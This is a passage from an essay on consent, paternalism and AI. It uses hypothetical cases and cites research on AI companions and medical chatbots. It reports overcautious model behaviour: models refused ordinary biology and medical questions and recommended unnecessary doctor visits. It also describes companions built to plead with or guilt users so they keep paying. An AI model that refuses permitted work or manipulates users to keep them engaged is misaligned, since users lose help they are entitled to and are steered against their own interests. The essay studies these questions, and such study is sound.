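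Why the risk is unknown also matters. If nobody could have learned how often the model errs on this compound, the pharmacist can accept that uncertainty. If the company skipped a cheap test because it feared the result, she has agreed to an uncertainty that the company created and probably did not mention. If that counted as informed acceptance, a company could get its customers' consent more easily by not researching its own product. Risks may also be unknown when someone else has modified an open-weight model, since the original developer's test results may no longer apply to it.

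The pharmacist is fairly well informed. She knows that nobody has measured the error rate for her compound and that the worst outcome is her own death. Most of the information she lacks could come only from the company.

### When the product changes the person who agreed

A hypothetical 58-year-old widower signs up for an AI companion in January. He has read that some users become attached, and he wants company in the evenings. By June he talks to it for three hours a night and sees less of his friends. When his daughter worries, he tells her that it was the best decision he has made in years. He would no longer choose an evening with friends over one with the companion, as he would have in January. If the companion caused this change, it is unclear how much his approval in June proves, or whether his agreement in January covered what happened.

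A change in preferences does not by itself cancel consent. People who marry, emigrate or have children expect to want different things afterwards, and often cannot tell in advance what they will want. L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) discusses such choices. Few people think a new mother's consent to parenthood was invalid because she now loves a child she had never met. Judging the widower's case requires evidence about what AI companions change in their users, and how.

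Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, tested how the effect of AI support depends on whether people chose it. They recruited 1,951 people for a survey and two experiments. In the experiments, people recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then assigned them to one or the other regardless of their choice, almost always at random, and told them which they had. Each pair texted for five minutes. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. The final analysis included 944 people.

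People who got the partner they had chosen rated the conversation somewhat better. The standardised effects were small, from 0.12 for empathy to 0.20 for wanting to continue, and came from people who had chosen the AI. In that group, those who got the AI rated it well above how the rest rated their human partners, by 0.72 points for empathy and 1.22 for satisfaction on the study's rating scales. Among people who had chosen a human, those who got the AI gave mostly the same ratings as those who got a human, although they were slightly more satisfied. Another AI model graded the AI's replies as equally empathetic whether or not people had chosen it, so choosing the AI seems to have changed how people experienced much the same replies.

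Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. Most of this gap came from people who had talked to a stranger and became more willing to do it again, perhaps because the strangers were less judgmental than they had expected. The share of this group choosing AI fell from about 62% to 45.5%. Five minutes with the chatbot hardly changed people's preference, since about 68% of those assigned to it had chosen AI beforehand.

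A longer trial with OpenAI did find that people became more willing to choose AI for discussing personal issues. For 28 days, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The share who would choose AI for these discussions rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5% (people could pick both). The share choosing AI rose by 11.6 percentage points among those assigned to personal topics and by 9.5 points among those with open-ended conversations, but fell by 1.2 points among those who discussed impersonal topics. At the end, the odds of choosing AI were about three times as high in the personal group as in the impersonal one, after adjusting for people's initial choices. Shi and colleagues asked people what they would choose but did not track whom they later turned to.

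In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) analysed the same trial, so the two papers are not independent evidence. They looked at loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. Besides the topics, they compared text with a neutral voice and an expressive voice. The assigned topics and voices had no significant effect on these outcomes. People who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but they chose how much to use it, and lonely people may have talked to it more. So in this trial personal conversations shifted people's stated preferences without detectably making them lonelier or more dependent.

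The widower's daughter might worry more about the findings of Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. The researchers adjusted the internal activity of an open-weight model, Llama 3.1 70B, to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user. A warm version joked, expressed emotions and showed an interest in the user, while a cold one was formal and distant. They assigned 2,028 British adults to different versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 had only one conversation.

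The warm versions started out 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the lead had shrunk to 4 points. People with warm versions also reported more sadness when conversations ended, by about 6 points on average over the month, and at the end their intention to seek AI companionship in future was about 6 points stronger. Their emotional and social health did not measurably improve. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a gap between "liking" and "wanting", which researchers also study in addiction. For every 23 people who used a warm model instead of a cold one, about one more showed a pattern of wanting the AI more while liking it less. When warm models were combined with emotional conversations, it was one more for every 11 people.

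The wider evidence on companions is mixed. Bengio and colleagues cite some studies that link heavy use to loneliness, emotional dependence and less contact with people, some in which chatbots reduced loneliness, and some that found no measurable effect on dependence or social health. They conclude that the effects seem to depend on the user, the chatbot's design and how people use it. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) found no significant effect on social health or relationships over 21 days. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews an experiment in which talking to a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube did and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another experiment it reviews, daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer relieved loneliness more than texting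 with a companion did.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) followed people for longer in *Living with AI Companions*, surveying 1,182 users of Character.AI, a popular companion service, and reaching 439 of them again about a year later. People who kept up intense use tended to report slightly lower wellbeing and less time with others in person. Most of the original group had dropped out of the study, and the survey cannot show whether the companion replaced friends or made up for their absence. Among the 439 people reached again, 108 had stopped using Character.AI, so stopping was at least possible for many users.

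### Learning, craving and hidden influence

None of these studies measured voluntariness directly, but they help to separate two explanations of the widower's change of mind. One is that he learned something. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, people who had wanted a human but talked to the AI found it more supportive than they had expected. If that impression was accurate, their new preference was better informed than their old one, and a reviewer who dismissed it would be penalising them for having learned more about the AI.

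The other explanation is craving. A person who keeps returning to something he enjoys less and less does not seem to have discovered that it is good. Kirk and colleagues found some evidence of this with AI companions, but only in a minority of users. About 23% of their participants showed the pattern, while 45% came to both like and want the AI more. The study measured "wanting" by sadness at the end of a conversation, and an extra 6 points of sadness does not make someone unable to stop or make the decision to continue involuntary.

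In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) suggest that relying on an AI for comfort becomes overreliance when it turns compulsive, pushes out other relationships or weakens the person's own judgment. A reviewer could look for these signs. They found behaviour of this general kind in 63.2% of 114 conversations donated by 110 adults, but observable harm in only 10.5%. A company that treated every such behaviour as proof of lost control would interrupt many people with no visible harm. Some users do describe losing control. In *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026) found accounts of addiction and relapse in two online forums about AI's harms. People join such forums because they are worried, so the posts can't be used to estimate how common the problem is.

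How the companion changed the widower's preferences also matters. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), which concerns social robots, argues that agreement is not consent if hidden influence produced the decision, however well informed the user is. Taken literally, this would invalidate many ordinary choices, since people rarely notice all the ways friends, music and advertising influence them. A more useful, narrower version is that influence undermines consent when it depends on the person not knowing about it. Suppose the companion acts hurt whenever the widower says goodnight because this keeps subscribers paying. If he would be angry to learn this, his continued use is weak evidence of what he wants. The objection is much weaker if he already knows and finds it charming.

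Chatbots may change people's moral and religious beliefs as well as whom they want to talk to. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports experiments in which chatbots shifted people's moral judgments in a chosen direction, and the shift persisted. A few participants in *Large Language Lovers* credited their companions with major changes of belief, such as leaving a religion. People also leave religions after talking to friends or reading books, and a conclusion reached through argument can be as much a person's own as one she started with. But if a companion is designed to steer its user's moral views, a person who signed up for company has not accepted that effect unless someone told her about it.

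A company can now warn users about some of these effects. Before the widower signs up, it could tell him that he may come to want the companion more while liking it less, and give him the odds that Kirk and colleagues found. That warning would be roughly as specific as many warnings on medicines. If he signs up anyway, he has accepted a known chance that he will change, much as a patient may accept that a drug could alter her mood.

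However, his consent in January should not settle the matter for good. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) describes an "autonomy trap", in which agreeing to something narrows a person's later choices in ways nobody could foresee at the time. The paper is about consent to the use of personal data, but something similar could happen to the widower if his friends stop calling. A company could ask him again after three months, ideally after a week without the companion, and show him how his use has grown. This would be soft paternalism, because the pause would be meant to find out what he wants. If he still wants to continue, his answer deserves more weight than one he gives halfway through a conversation, though it would not be conclusive, because a craving can last longer than a week.

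### How much consent is enough

Few decisions fully meet all four conditions. People choose careers, surgeons and spouses with partial information and mixed motives, so a review body has to decide how closely a decision must meet the conditions. Feinberg argued that a choice need only be voluntary enough for the purpose, and that the standard should rise with the probability, severity and irreversibility of the harm.

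On this view, a short notice would be enough for a free week with a mild companion that the user can delete at any time. An intense companion that remembers everything and discourages him from leaving would need better disclosure and repeated consent. Because the pharmacist's schedule could kill her, a company could reasonably ask her to show that she understands the risks, and perhaps to wait a day. It should ask for less if she wanted a dose of an ordinary antihistamine.

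A reviewer can misuse the sliding scale to refuse everyone. Nobody understands a large AI model completely, so a reviewer can always find one more fact that a user has missed. The reviewer can also treat the pharmacist's illness as a sign that she is desperate, and her willingness to accept a serious risk as a sign that she does not understand it. A reviewer who reasons this way is practising hard paternalism while describing it as concern about consent.

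The sliding scale can still be fair if the review body commits in advance to what a user must know or do for each level of risk. It could publish these requirements and apply the same standard that society accepts for comparable dangers, such as joining a drug trial or climbing a high mountain. It should not penalize the pharmacist for not knowing something that the company has kept secret or neglected to measure. It should also record how many people pass, because if a thousand competent adults apply and all fail, the most likely explanation is that the body had already decided to refuse.

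## Arguments for letting informed adults accept the risk

If the pharmacist catches the planted tenfold error, waits a day and still wants her dosing schedule, her acceptance is about as informed as the company can make it. Refusing her for her own good would then be hard paternalism. Philosophers have given several reasons for thinking this wrong, though some are much stronger against a government ban than against a company that declines to help.

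### Sovereignty

Feinberg thought that a person has the same kind of authority over her own life that a country has over its territory. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A competent adult is sovereign over choices that mainly affect herself.
2. A sovereign may choose badly. Other people do not gain the right to overrule her by showing that they would have chosen better.
3. Whether to run a self-regarding risk that she understands is one of these choices.
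4. Therefore nobody may overrule her informed acceptance of such a risk for her own good.

Feinberg (1983), in *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy*, contrasts sovereignty, which a state holds by right, with home rule, which a central government grants to a region and can take back. *Feinberg's Anti-Paternalism and the Balancing Strategy* (2005) quotes him as calling sovereignty "an all or nothing concept", which means the state may not interfere even when a little coercion would prevent a large harm.

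In *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Arneson calls this kind of absolutism fanaticism. A seat-belt law and a theocracy that dictates every important decision both override people's choices for their own good, but the seat-belt law takes away very little freedom. Arneson thinks we should interfere when the interference is slight and the good at stake is enormous. Suppose the company gave the pharmacist her schedule but capped the dose below the amount that had killed every animal in earlier tests. She would lose almost nothing, and the cap might save her life.

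A defender of sovereignty can reply that Feinberg's theory already handles many of these cases, because it requires a choice to be more clearly voluntary the more dangerous it is. For the remaining cases, the defender can treat sovereignty as a weighty right that very strong reasons sometimes override. The pharmacist still has a good case on this weaker view, because an outright refusal takes away the one treatment she thinks might work, which is more than a slight interference. But reviewers would then have to weigh her right against her welfare, and they may do so badly.

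A bigger limitation is that sovereignty does not entitle anyone to other people's help. Peru is a sovereign state, but Chile does not have to sell it anything. The argument counts most strongly against a government that forbids a willing company to answer the pharmacist. A user's account with an AI company is more like home rule, because the company grants it and can withdraw it. Arneson points out that Feinberg was writing mainly about criminal law and accepted cigarette taxes meant to discourage smoking. Feinberg also admitted that the boundaries of a person's own domain are "entirely obscure and controversial". The pharmacist's body is surely within her domain, but it is less clear whether a schedule she posts online is.

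### Disrespect

The political philosopher Jonathan Quong, in *Liberalism Without Perfection* (2011), bases his objection on what paternalists think of the people they overrule:

1. Someone who overrules an adult for her own good is acting on a negative judgment of her ability to pursue her own interests.
2. Acting on that judgment treats her as if she lacked an ability that citizens normally credit each other with.
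3. Treating a competent adult as less than an equal is wrong unless there is a strong enough reason for it.
4. Therefore overruling her for her own good is wrong unless there is a strong enough reason for it.

This conclusion is more modest than Feinberg's, since it allows exceptions from the start. It also applies more easily to companies, because a company can treat a customer as incapable without taking away anything she had a right to.

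The negative judgment may be correct, however. *Paternalism at a Distance* reports an objection from several writers that if someone has good evidence about a person's capacities, it is hard to see why acting on it would be wrong just because the judgment is unflattering. If a company tested thousands of users and found that most of them missed dangerous dosing errors, it would be odd to call the company disrespectful for believing the results.

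Quong's defenders can answer that an accurate judgment of someone's abilities does not settle who should decide. A political scientist could probably show that some voters understand tax policy poorly, but few people would take away those voters' right to vote. Adults above some minimum level of competence have an equal right to vote, and the same could be true of the right to make decisions about one's own body.

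The pharmacist can also complain that the company's evidence is about other people. She has passed its test, so if it still refuses her because the average user would fail, it is ignoring what it knows about her. Her complaint would be weaker if the company had no practical way to tell her apart from a sixteen-year-old, because it could then refuse both without judging her in particular. So the objection from disrespect becomes stronger as companies get better at checking what individual users understand.

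### Knowledge

Mill defended liberty partly on the ground that people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else does. Applied to a reviewer, the argument is:

1. Whether a self-regarding risk is worth taking depends on the facts about the risk and on what the person wants from her life.
2. A reviewer can tell her most of what it knows about the risk, but she cannot easily tell the reviewer everything she knows about her aims.
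3. Once the reviewer has told her the facts, she is therefore usually in a better position to decide.
4. A reviewer who decides for her will tend to rely on its own preferences instead.
5. Therefore she will usually do better by her own standards if she decides for herself.

The fourth premise is a claim about how people behave, and Grossmann (2024) tested a similar claim in two experiments in *Knowledge and Freedom*. Students played policymakers who could either impose an option on another person or let that person choose. The options were a certain €15 and a lottery with an 80% chance of €20 and a 20% chance of nothing. The policymakers knew these odds and had no money at stake.

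Most people respect an informed choice. In the first experiment, with 300 students in Cologne, the chooser learned about the lottery by watching sample draws, and policymakers intervened less often as the number of draws increased. In the second, with 600 students from Cologne and Maastricht, 22% of policymakers intervened when the chooser knew nothing about the odds, compared with about 8% when the chooser knew them exactly.

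Participants in Grossmann's study intervened more often when they could not tell what the chooser knew. When there was a 50% chance that the chooser was fully informed and a 50% chance that he knew nothing, 31% intervened, more than when he certainly knew nothing. Grossmann could only speculate about why. A company that cannot tell whether a user has understood its warnings is in much the same position as these participants.

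Policymakers who intervened often imposed the option they preferred themselves. When the chooser was uninformed, policymakers who preferred the certain €15 were about 26 percentage points more likely to impose it than those who preferred the lottery. In another part of the experiment, policymakers learned which option the chooser would have picked with full information. They took this into account, but they also favoured the certain €15. When policymaker and chooser both preferred the €15, 43 of the 54 policymakers who intervened imposed it. When both preferred the lottery, only 12 of the 23 who intervened imposed it, and the other 11 imposed the €15.

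That last result comes from very few people, and students deciding about €15 are unlike professionals deciding about a dangerous drug. Still, it supports the fourth premise, and it also suggests that reviewers may be more cautious for other people than they would be for themselves. The experiment does not test whether people are good judges of their own aims.

Adults are sometimes not the best judges of their own interests. A company that offers an AI companion to a widower may have watched thousands of similar customers, and it may predict better than he can how he will feel later. But the company can share this prediction with him. If he hears that many people like him regret signing up, and he signs up anyway, the company would need some further reason to think that he is wrong about himself. This argument is weaker when people cannot use the information, for example because they misunderstand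 probabilities or already have a strong craving.

A reviewer could also keep people uninformed and then use their ignorance as a reason to overrule them. In Grossmann's experiment, 290 students acting as policymakers decided whether to reveal the odds and whether to intervene. Of the 54 who kept the odds hidden, 24% intervened, compared with 6% of those who revealed them. He estimates that about 3% of participants withheld information to justify intervening. That share is small, but a company has much stronger reasons than these students did to keep quiet about its product's faults.

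### Lost benefits

If the pharmacist follows a model's schedule and dies, there will be a chat log, a grieving family and perhaps a lawsuit. If the model refuses and her illness kills her, the death certificate will name the illness. The argument from lost benefits starts from this difference:

1. Withholding a useful capability harms some people who would have used it well.
2. These harms are harder to see than the harms that follow from releasing it.
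3. Reviewers who respond mainly to the harms they see will therefore withhold too much.
4. An informed adult's wish to use a capability is evidence of a benefit that they would otherwise miss.
5. Therefore reviewers should give that wish more weight than they are inclined to.

*Position: The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* (Guo, Du and colleagues, 2025) argues that overcautious health answers can worsen anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder, and can lead to needless tests and doctor's visits. In August 2025, the team asked the web versions of three chatbots 21 questions based on the worries of two co-authors who have or had the disorder. Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended an unnecessary medical visit in 11 answers and refused to answer 3 questions. GPT-5 recommended such a visit 4 times and Qwen never did, and neither refused any questions. One question was from someone worried about rabies because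 a passing dog might have touched them. Gemini advised treating any skin exposed to saliva and contacting the medical authorities right away.

This evidence is weak. One author labelled the answers, a second rater agreed only moderately with the labels on a sample of ten, and nobody measured how the answers affected actual users. The models are also more than a year old.

Newer models rarely refuse ordinary medical questions. *HealMed* (2026) found refusal rates below 0.5% for four OpenAI and Google models across nine languages. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), which used 610 conversations about mental health, Claude Opus 5 refused 10, Claude Fable 5 refused 3, and the other models refused none. Opus 5 mostly refused questions about psychiatric medication and requests from clinicians about patient care, so it might still have refused the pharmacist.

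Newer models send people to the doctor too readily in some tests but not in others. In *CARE-Bench*, Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026) gave 11 models descriptions of symptoms that became more complete as the patient said more. When the right response was self-care or a further question, GPT-5.5 recommended professional care 43% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 34%. But in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 advised more urgent care than necessary in only 5% to 7% of answers to respiratory questions. *Large language models for late-life depression* found that three chatbots were too relaxed more often than they were too cautious. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that older models such as GPT-4o recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians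 did.

The problem that Guo and colleagues described persists in some kinds of conversation, mostly as needless referrals. The highest refusal rates are in biology, and they probably have a different cause. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) found that Fable 5 refused 17% of questions from a medical licensing test and 1,115 of 1,122 questions about diagnosing rare diseases. GPT-5 and two older Claude models refused at most 0.4% on the same written tests. Fable 5 correctly answered 97% of the licensing questions it didn't refuse. *RefusalBench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 refused about 92% of harmless biology research prompts.

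In the licensing test, 92% of Fable 5's refusals were on questions from the basic science part. This suggests that filters meant to stop biological weapons were blocking ordinary medical questions, rather than that Anthropic was worried about patients. If so, users still lose real benefits, but the filters should be criticized as inaccurate rather than paternalistic. Okonkwo and colleagues used Anthropic's API and got no answer from a substitute model. People using the ordinary app may lose less, because an older model is meant to answer instead.

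Someone might accept all of this and still prefer cautious models, because a needless appointment wastes an afternoon and some money, while a missed emergency can kill. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi et al., 2026) found that ChatGPT Health made both kinds of error. It recommended too much care in 65% of nonurgent cases and too little in 52% of emergencies, although the emergency figure is based on only two conditions, asthma and a complication of diabetes.

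Guo and colleagues reply that a model can become less overcautious without becoming reckless if it gets better at telling the cases apart. Results from CARE-Bench show that this is difficult. When Hua and colleagues told the models to be brief, safe and action-oriented, GPT-5.5 missed needed care much less often (6% instead of 23%), but its rate of unnecessary referrals rose from 43% to 57%. Asking more questions looks more promising, since even with the instruction, the models asked for more information only about a third of the time when that was the right step. A model that first asked the pharmacist about her liver tests and other medicines could be both safer and more useful to her.

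### Access to medicines as a test case

Governments have faced a similar conflict over drugs for decades. The philosopher Jessica Flanigan argues in *Pharmaceutical Freedom* (2017) that adults have a right to medicate themselves. Doctors must respect an informed patient's refusal of treatment, even when it would save her life. The usual reasons are that it is her body and that she knows what matters to her. Flanigan thinks the same reasons apply when a patient wants a drug that her doctor advises against. Flanigan would let regulators test and certify drugs but not forbid adults to buy uncertified ones. She accepts restrictions where a drug endangers others, as antibiotics do when overuse breeds resistant bacteria.

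American courts have not accepted a right like this. Abigail Burroughs, a student with cancer, died in 2001 at the age of 21 after failing to get experimental drugs. Her father founded the Abigail Alliance, which argued that terminally ill patients have a constitutional right to drugs that have passed the first stage of safety testing. A panel of the federal appeals court in Washington agreed in 2006, but the full court reversed this in 2007 by eight votes to two. It found no such right in the country's history and traditions, and left elected politicians to balance the risks and benefits.

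The Right to Try Act, which Congress passed in 2018, lets patients with life-threatening diseases ask manufacturers for unapproved drugs without the Food and Drug Administration's permission. Patients must have run out of approved treatments, be unable to join a trial, and give written informed consent. The drug must have completed a first-stage trial. Manufacturers can still refuse, and few patients have received drugs this way. The agency had already been granting nearly all requests under an older programme, so its permission was seldom the main obstacle.

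The pharmacist resembles these patients, and the company resembles the manufacturer. A right to try for AI would protect a company that wanted to help her, but it would not require a reluctant company to do so. Flanigan's argument has the same limit, since it gives patients a right to buy only from a willing seller.

The comparison fails on testing. A first-stage trial provides some safety data about the same substance that every later patient gets. A model writes a new answer to each question, so good results on other people's questions are weaker evidence about how it will answer the pharmacist's. She therefore knows less about the risk she is accepting than a patient under the Right to Try Act does, unless the company has tested the model on very similar compounds.

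Another difference between models and drugs favours access. Castro's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argues that models are information products and resemble publishing more than pharmaceuticals. The United States generally does not require publishers to get approval in advance. On this view, forbidding a model to explain a dose is more like banning a pharmacology textbook than banning a pill. The analogy works fairly well for the dosing schedule but badly for the pharmacist's request to probe a hospital's computers, because a textbook cannot carry out the probing. The analogy also supports letting the company decide what its model provides, since publishers are free to decide what they print.

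Blocking a whole model withholds thousands of unrelated uses, whereas a regulator that rejects a drug withholds one treatment. The debate over medicines is therefore a better guide to deciding whether to filter out a single capability than to deciding whether to stop a release.

### Reviewers who misuse their power

The arguments so far assume that the reviewer is honest and wants to protect people, but real reviewers may favour the companies they oversee, punish political opponents or refuse anything that could embarrass them. The power to refuse people something for their own good makes these abuses easier, because for almost any capability, a reviewer can claim that some users would be better off without it.

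Castro wrote in May 2026, after the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett suggested an order requiring advanced models to be "proven safe" before release, as drugs are. Castro warns that once companies need the government's permission, "technical decisions inevitably become political ones." His example is Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, in which the government would have had far more leverage if it could have held up all of the company's commercial releases. He also expects long delays and thinks determined wrongdoers would use models from abroad.

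The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made a similar case after the suspension of Fable 5. It predicts that an agency with power over releases would eventually serve the industry or punish companies that the administration dislikes. It thinks the risk of retaliation is especially high for AI because people use it to express themselves. It objects mainly that the 2026 decisions held models to no public standard, so "no one knows what would make them safe enough to release". Anthropic had to negotiate in private to get the controls lifted.

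But Cato also says that this informal system is in some ways worse than formal licensing. It considers drug-style approval deeply flawed, yet notes that such a regime at least has to decide on technical grounds, publish its reasons and hear appeals. It wants Congress to pass a law that limits review to significant risks and subjects the reviewers to oversight. This is close to the standard reply to the argument from abuse, that bad review calls for better procedure rather than an end to review. Lazar (2024) defends a general version of this reply in *Lecture I: Governing the Algorithmic City*, arguing that the power to govern people through algorithms can be legitimate if it serves justified ends, follows proper procedures and belongs to someone with the authority to use it.

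Better procedure would address much of what Cato describes. Published criteria and written reasons make favouritism easier to spot, and an independent appeal gives a company some protection against retaliation. Fear of blame is harder to remove. An official who approves a model that later kills someone may have to explain it to Congress, but nobody holds a hearing about a treatment that a patient never learned of. A deadline after which a model is automatically cleared would help, as would a duty to estimate how much each refusal harms the people it affects, but wrongly approving a model would still be more dangerous to an official's career than wrongly refusing one.

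Ending government review would also leave the companies' own reviewers in place. Lazar counts ChatGPT and Claude among the systems that exercise this kind of power, so his conditions apply to an AI company's safety committee as well as to a government agency. Such a committee refused the pharmacist. It gave her no specific reason and nobody to appeal to, so she cannot show it that she passed the test.

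## Arguments for overriding informed acceptance

If a company refuses the pharmacist after she has passed its test, it needs a better reason than doubt about what she understood. It might argue that she is choosing badly by her own standards, that she could lose the freedom to choose again, or that other people will pay for her care if the compound damages her liver. It might also accept everything she says about herself but argue that its rule has to cover a million other users, some of whom would hurt themselves.

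### Means that defeat people's own ends

The philosopher Sarah Conly thinks governments should ban cigarettes and trans fats, shrink restaurant portions and control how much debt people can run up. Conly, in *Against Autonomy* (2013), does not want officials to tell people what to value. Her complaint is that people are bad at getting what they already value:

1. Adults have aims of their own, such as living a long life or retiring with enough money.
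2. They often choose means that defeat those aims, and psychologists can predict many of these mistakes.
3. Information, warnings and higher prices leave many of the mistakes in place.
4. The state may remove an option when this gives people more of what they want than it costs them.
5. Some options meet this condition, so the state may remove them, even from people who know the facts.

Conly imagines a man about to drink antifreeze because he thinks it is a sports drink. She would tell him, and if he refused to believe her, she would pull his arm away. Most people would do the same, so in her view they already accept some force against a competent adult who has heard the facts. Smoking is her main example of a mistake that education has not corrected. About 20% of American adults still smoked when she wrote, and she thought most of them wished they didn't.

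Conly also criticizes the distinction between soft and hard paternalism. A motorcyclist may know the injury statistics without vividly imagining life with a brain injury. He is informed if knowing the figures is enough, but perhaps not if he has to appreciate what they mean. Conly thinks no neutral definition can settle which standard is right. Even the pharmacist might fail the stricter standard. Catching a tenfold error shows that she can read a dosing schedule, but she may have only a vague idea of what liver failure is like. Conly would ask whether refusing her does more good than harm, counting her resentment as a harm, rather than whether she is informed.

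In his 2013 review of *Against Autonomy*, Dworkin objects that many of Conly's examples assume people put their health first. Some cancer patients refuse chemotherapy so that they can still have children. Robert Jackson, a US Supreme Court justice, kept working despite warnings that it would shorten his life. These people may have made no mistake about means, because they wanted something else more than a longer life. If the pharmacist would rather risk death than live with her illness, Conly's second premise doesn't apply to her unless someone can show that the schedule is a poor way to escape the illness. Conly could answer that such people are unusual and that laws have to fit typical cases, but her argument would then rest on the need for general rules rather than on a problem with the pharmacist's own choice.

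Dworkin also asks whether imprudence deserves punishment. Conly would rather outlaw cigarette production than punish smokers, but Dworkin points out that the state would then be jailing manufacturers for supplying customers who sought them out. An AI company can withhold a capability without punishing anyone, so this objection counts mainly against a government that threatens to punish a company willing to provide it.

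Conly's argument is strongest for cigarettes because researchers have measured the harm for decades and smokers regret starting. Nobody has comparable evidence about self-dosing with an AI model's help, and the evidence on AI companions is small and mixed. She also trusts outsiders to judge better because they are not tempted. But a company that sells companion subscriptions is strongly tempted by the revenue, and one that fears lawsuits is tempted to refuse too much.

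Some bioethicists accept hard paternalism only under tighter conditions. *Respecting living kidney donor autonomy* describes three conditions that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress proposed for doctors. The intervention must be likely to prevent a serious harm, its expected benefits must outweigh its harms, and there must be no alternative that restricts the patient's autonomy less. Flatly refusing the pharmacist would fail the last condition if capping the dose would remove most of the danger.

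### Freedom to choose again

Mill opposed paternalism, but he thought the law was right not to enforce a contract in which a man sells himself into slavery. He argued in *On Liberty* that the principle of freedom cannot require someone to be "free not to be free". The argument can be put this way:

1. Other people should respect a person's choices about her own life because her freedom matters.
2. A few choices would destroy nearly all of her later freedom.
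3. Concern for her freedom is therefore no reason to uphold those choices, and it is some reason to resist them.
4. Therefore others may refuse to give effect to them.

Dworkin notes that a paternalist who could interfere only to increase a person's own liberty could do so in far fewer cases than Conly wants. Stopping someone from buying sugary drinks, for example, does not increase his liberty, even if it makes him healthier.

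Mill's remedy for voluntary slavery contracts was mild. The law would refuse to enforce them, but a person could still serve a master without pay for as long as he wished and leave at any time. Mill also suggested that people should have some freedom to withdraw from nearly every agreement that does not concern money.

Dependence on a chatbot is very different from slavery because the widower can delete his companion, as many users do, while a slave's owner can keep him by force. It is more like slavery when a company makes it hard to leave, for example by charging a cancellation fee or training the companion to plead with people who try to go. Mill's remedy works well here, since a regulator could void the fee and forbid the pleading while letting the widower keep his companion.

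A severely addicted user may be unable to stop even when nothing external prevents him. His continued use is then not voluntary, and soft paternalism already permits others to step in. The argument from future freedom adds something only if a person freely chooses a product that will probably leave him unable to choose later. There would be a good case for withdrawing an AI companion that did this to most of its users. The craving that Kirk and colleagues found in a minority of users falls well short of that.

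If the risk of the pharmacist dying and losing all her future choices were enough to justify a refusal, it would also justify banning climbing on high mountains and forcing blood transfusions on people who decline them. Her illness also limits her freedom. Someone who can barely leave her bed may reasonably accept a small risk of death for a good chance of walking again, and taking that risk may increase the freedom she can expect to have.

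### Costs that other people pay

If the compound destroys the pharmacist's liver, a hospital will treat her and other people will pay most of the bill. Her daughter may have to give up work to look after her. The argument from shared costs runs:

1. People who take serious risks sometimes need expensive care.
2. Their families, insurers and fellow taxpayers bear much of the cost and did not agree to the risk.
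3. People may protect themselves against costs that others impose on them.
4. Therefore they may limit the risks that someone takes with her own body.

One argument for overriding informed acceptance is that the public must pay for the care of people who accept a risk and are injured. This argument appeals to harm to others, so it is not strictly paternalistic. Dworkin distrusted this reasoning about "public charges" in the case of motorcycle helmets. If it were sufficient, it would also justify a health system in forbidding skiing, late motherhood and diets high in processed meat.

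Risky habits can also save public money. *Lifetime Medical Costs of Obesity* (van Baal et al., 2008) estimated that Dutch smokers cost the health system less over their lives than people who neither smoked nor were obese, because smokers died younger. Few people would conclude that the state should encourage smoking. If officials would ignore the savings from one risky habit, money is probably not their main reason for stopping another that raises costs. Leaving the pharmacist's illness untreated also costs money, which a reviewer overlooks by counting only the cost of a failed experiment.

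When the costs of a risk are real, there are less restrictive ways to deal with them than refusing the person who accepts it. Governments tax cigarettes, and insurers charge some climbers more. A company could likewise require proof of insurance before helping someone with an experimental treatment, although this would favour the rich.

Her family has a stronger claim than the taxpayers, because a dependent child cannot share the loss of a mother with millions of other people or replace her. Even so, most countries let parents of young children work on fishing boats and join the army. A reviewer applying the same standard could ask the pharmacist whether anyone depends on her and make sure she has thought about them, but probably could not refuse her on that ground alone.

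### One rule for a million users

All of these arguments require some claim about the pharmacist or her circumstances. The argument from rules requires none, which is why it is the hardest for her to answer:

1. A reviewer often has to set one policy for everyone who uses a model.
2. Some users understand the risk and some do not, and the reviewer cannot tell them apart.
3. A user who does not understand it may lose far more than an informed user gains.
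4. The reviewer should choose the policy with the better total result.
5. Therefore it should sometimes withhold a capability from everyone, even if most users could give informed acceptance.

Suppose a million people would use a model's advice on experimental drugs. The 95% who are informed would gain an average of 1 unit of wellbeing each, and the 5% who are not would lose 30 units each. Release would produce 950,000 units of gains and 1,500,000 units of losses, a net loss of 550,000. Withholding the advice is therefore better overall, even though the informed 95% would have benefited on average.

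The share of informed users at which release breaks even follows from a short calculation. Let p be the share of users who are informed, b the average benefit to each of them, and L the average loss to each of the others. Release does more good than harm when

pb > (1 − p)L

Adding pL to both sides gives p(L + b) > L, and therefore

p > L/(L + b)

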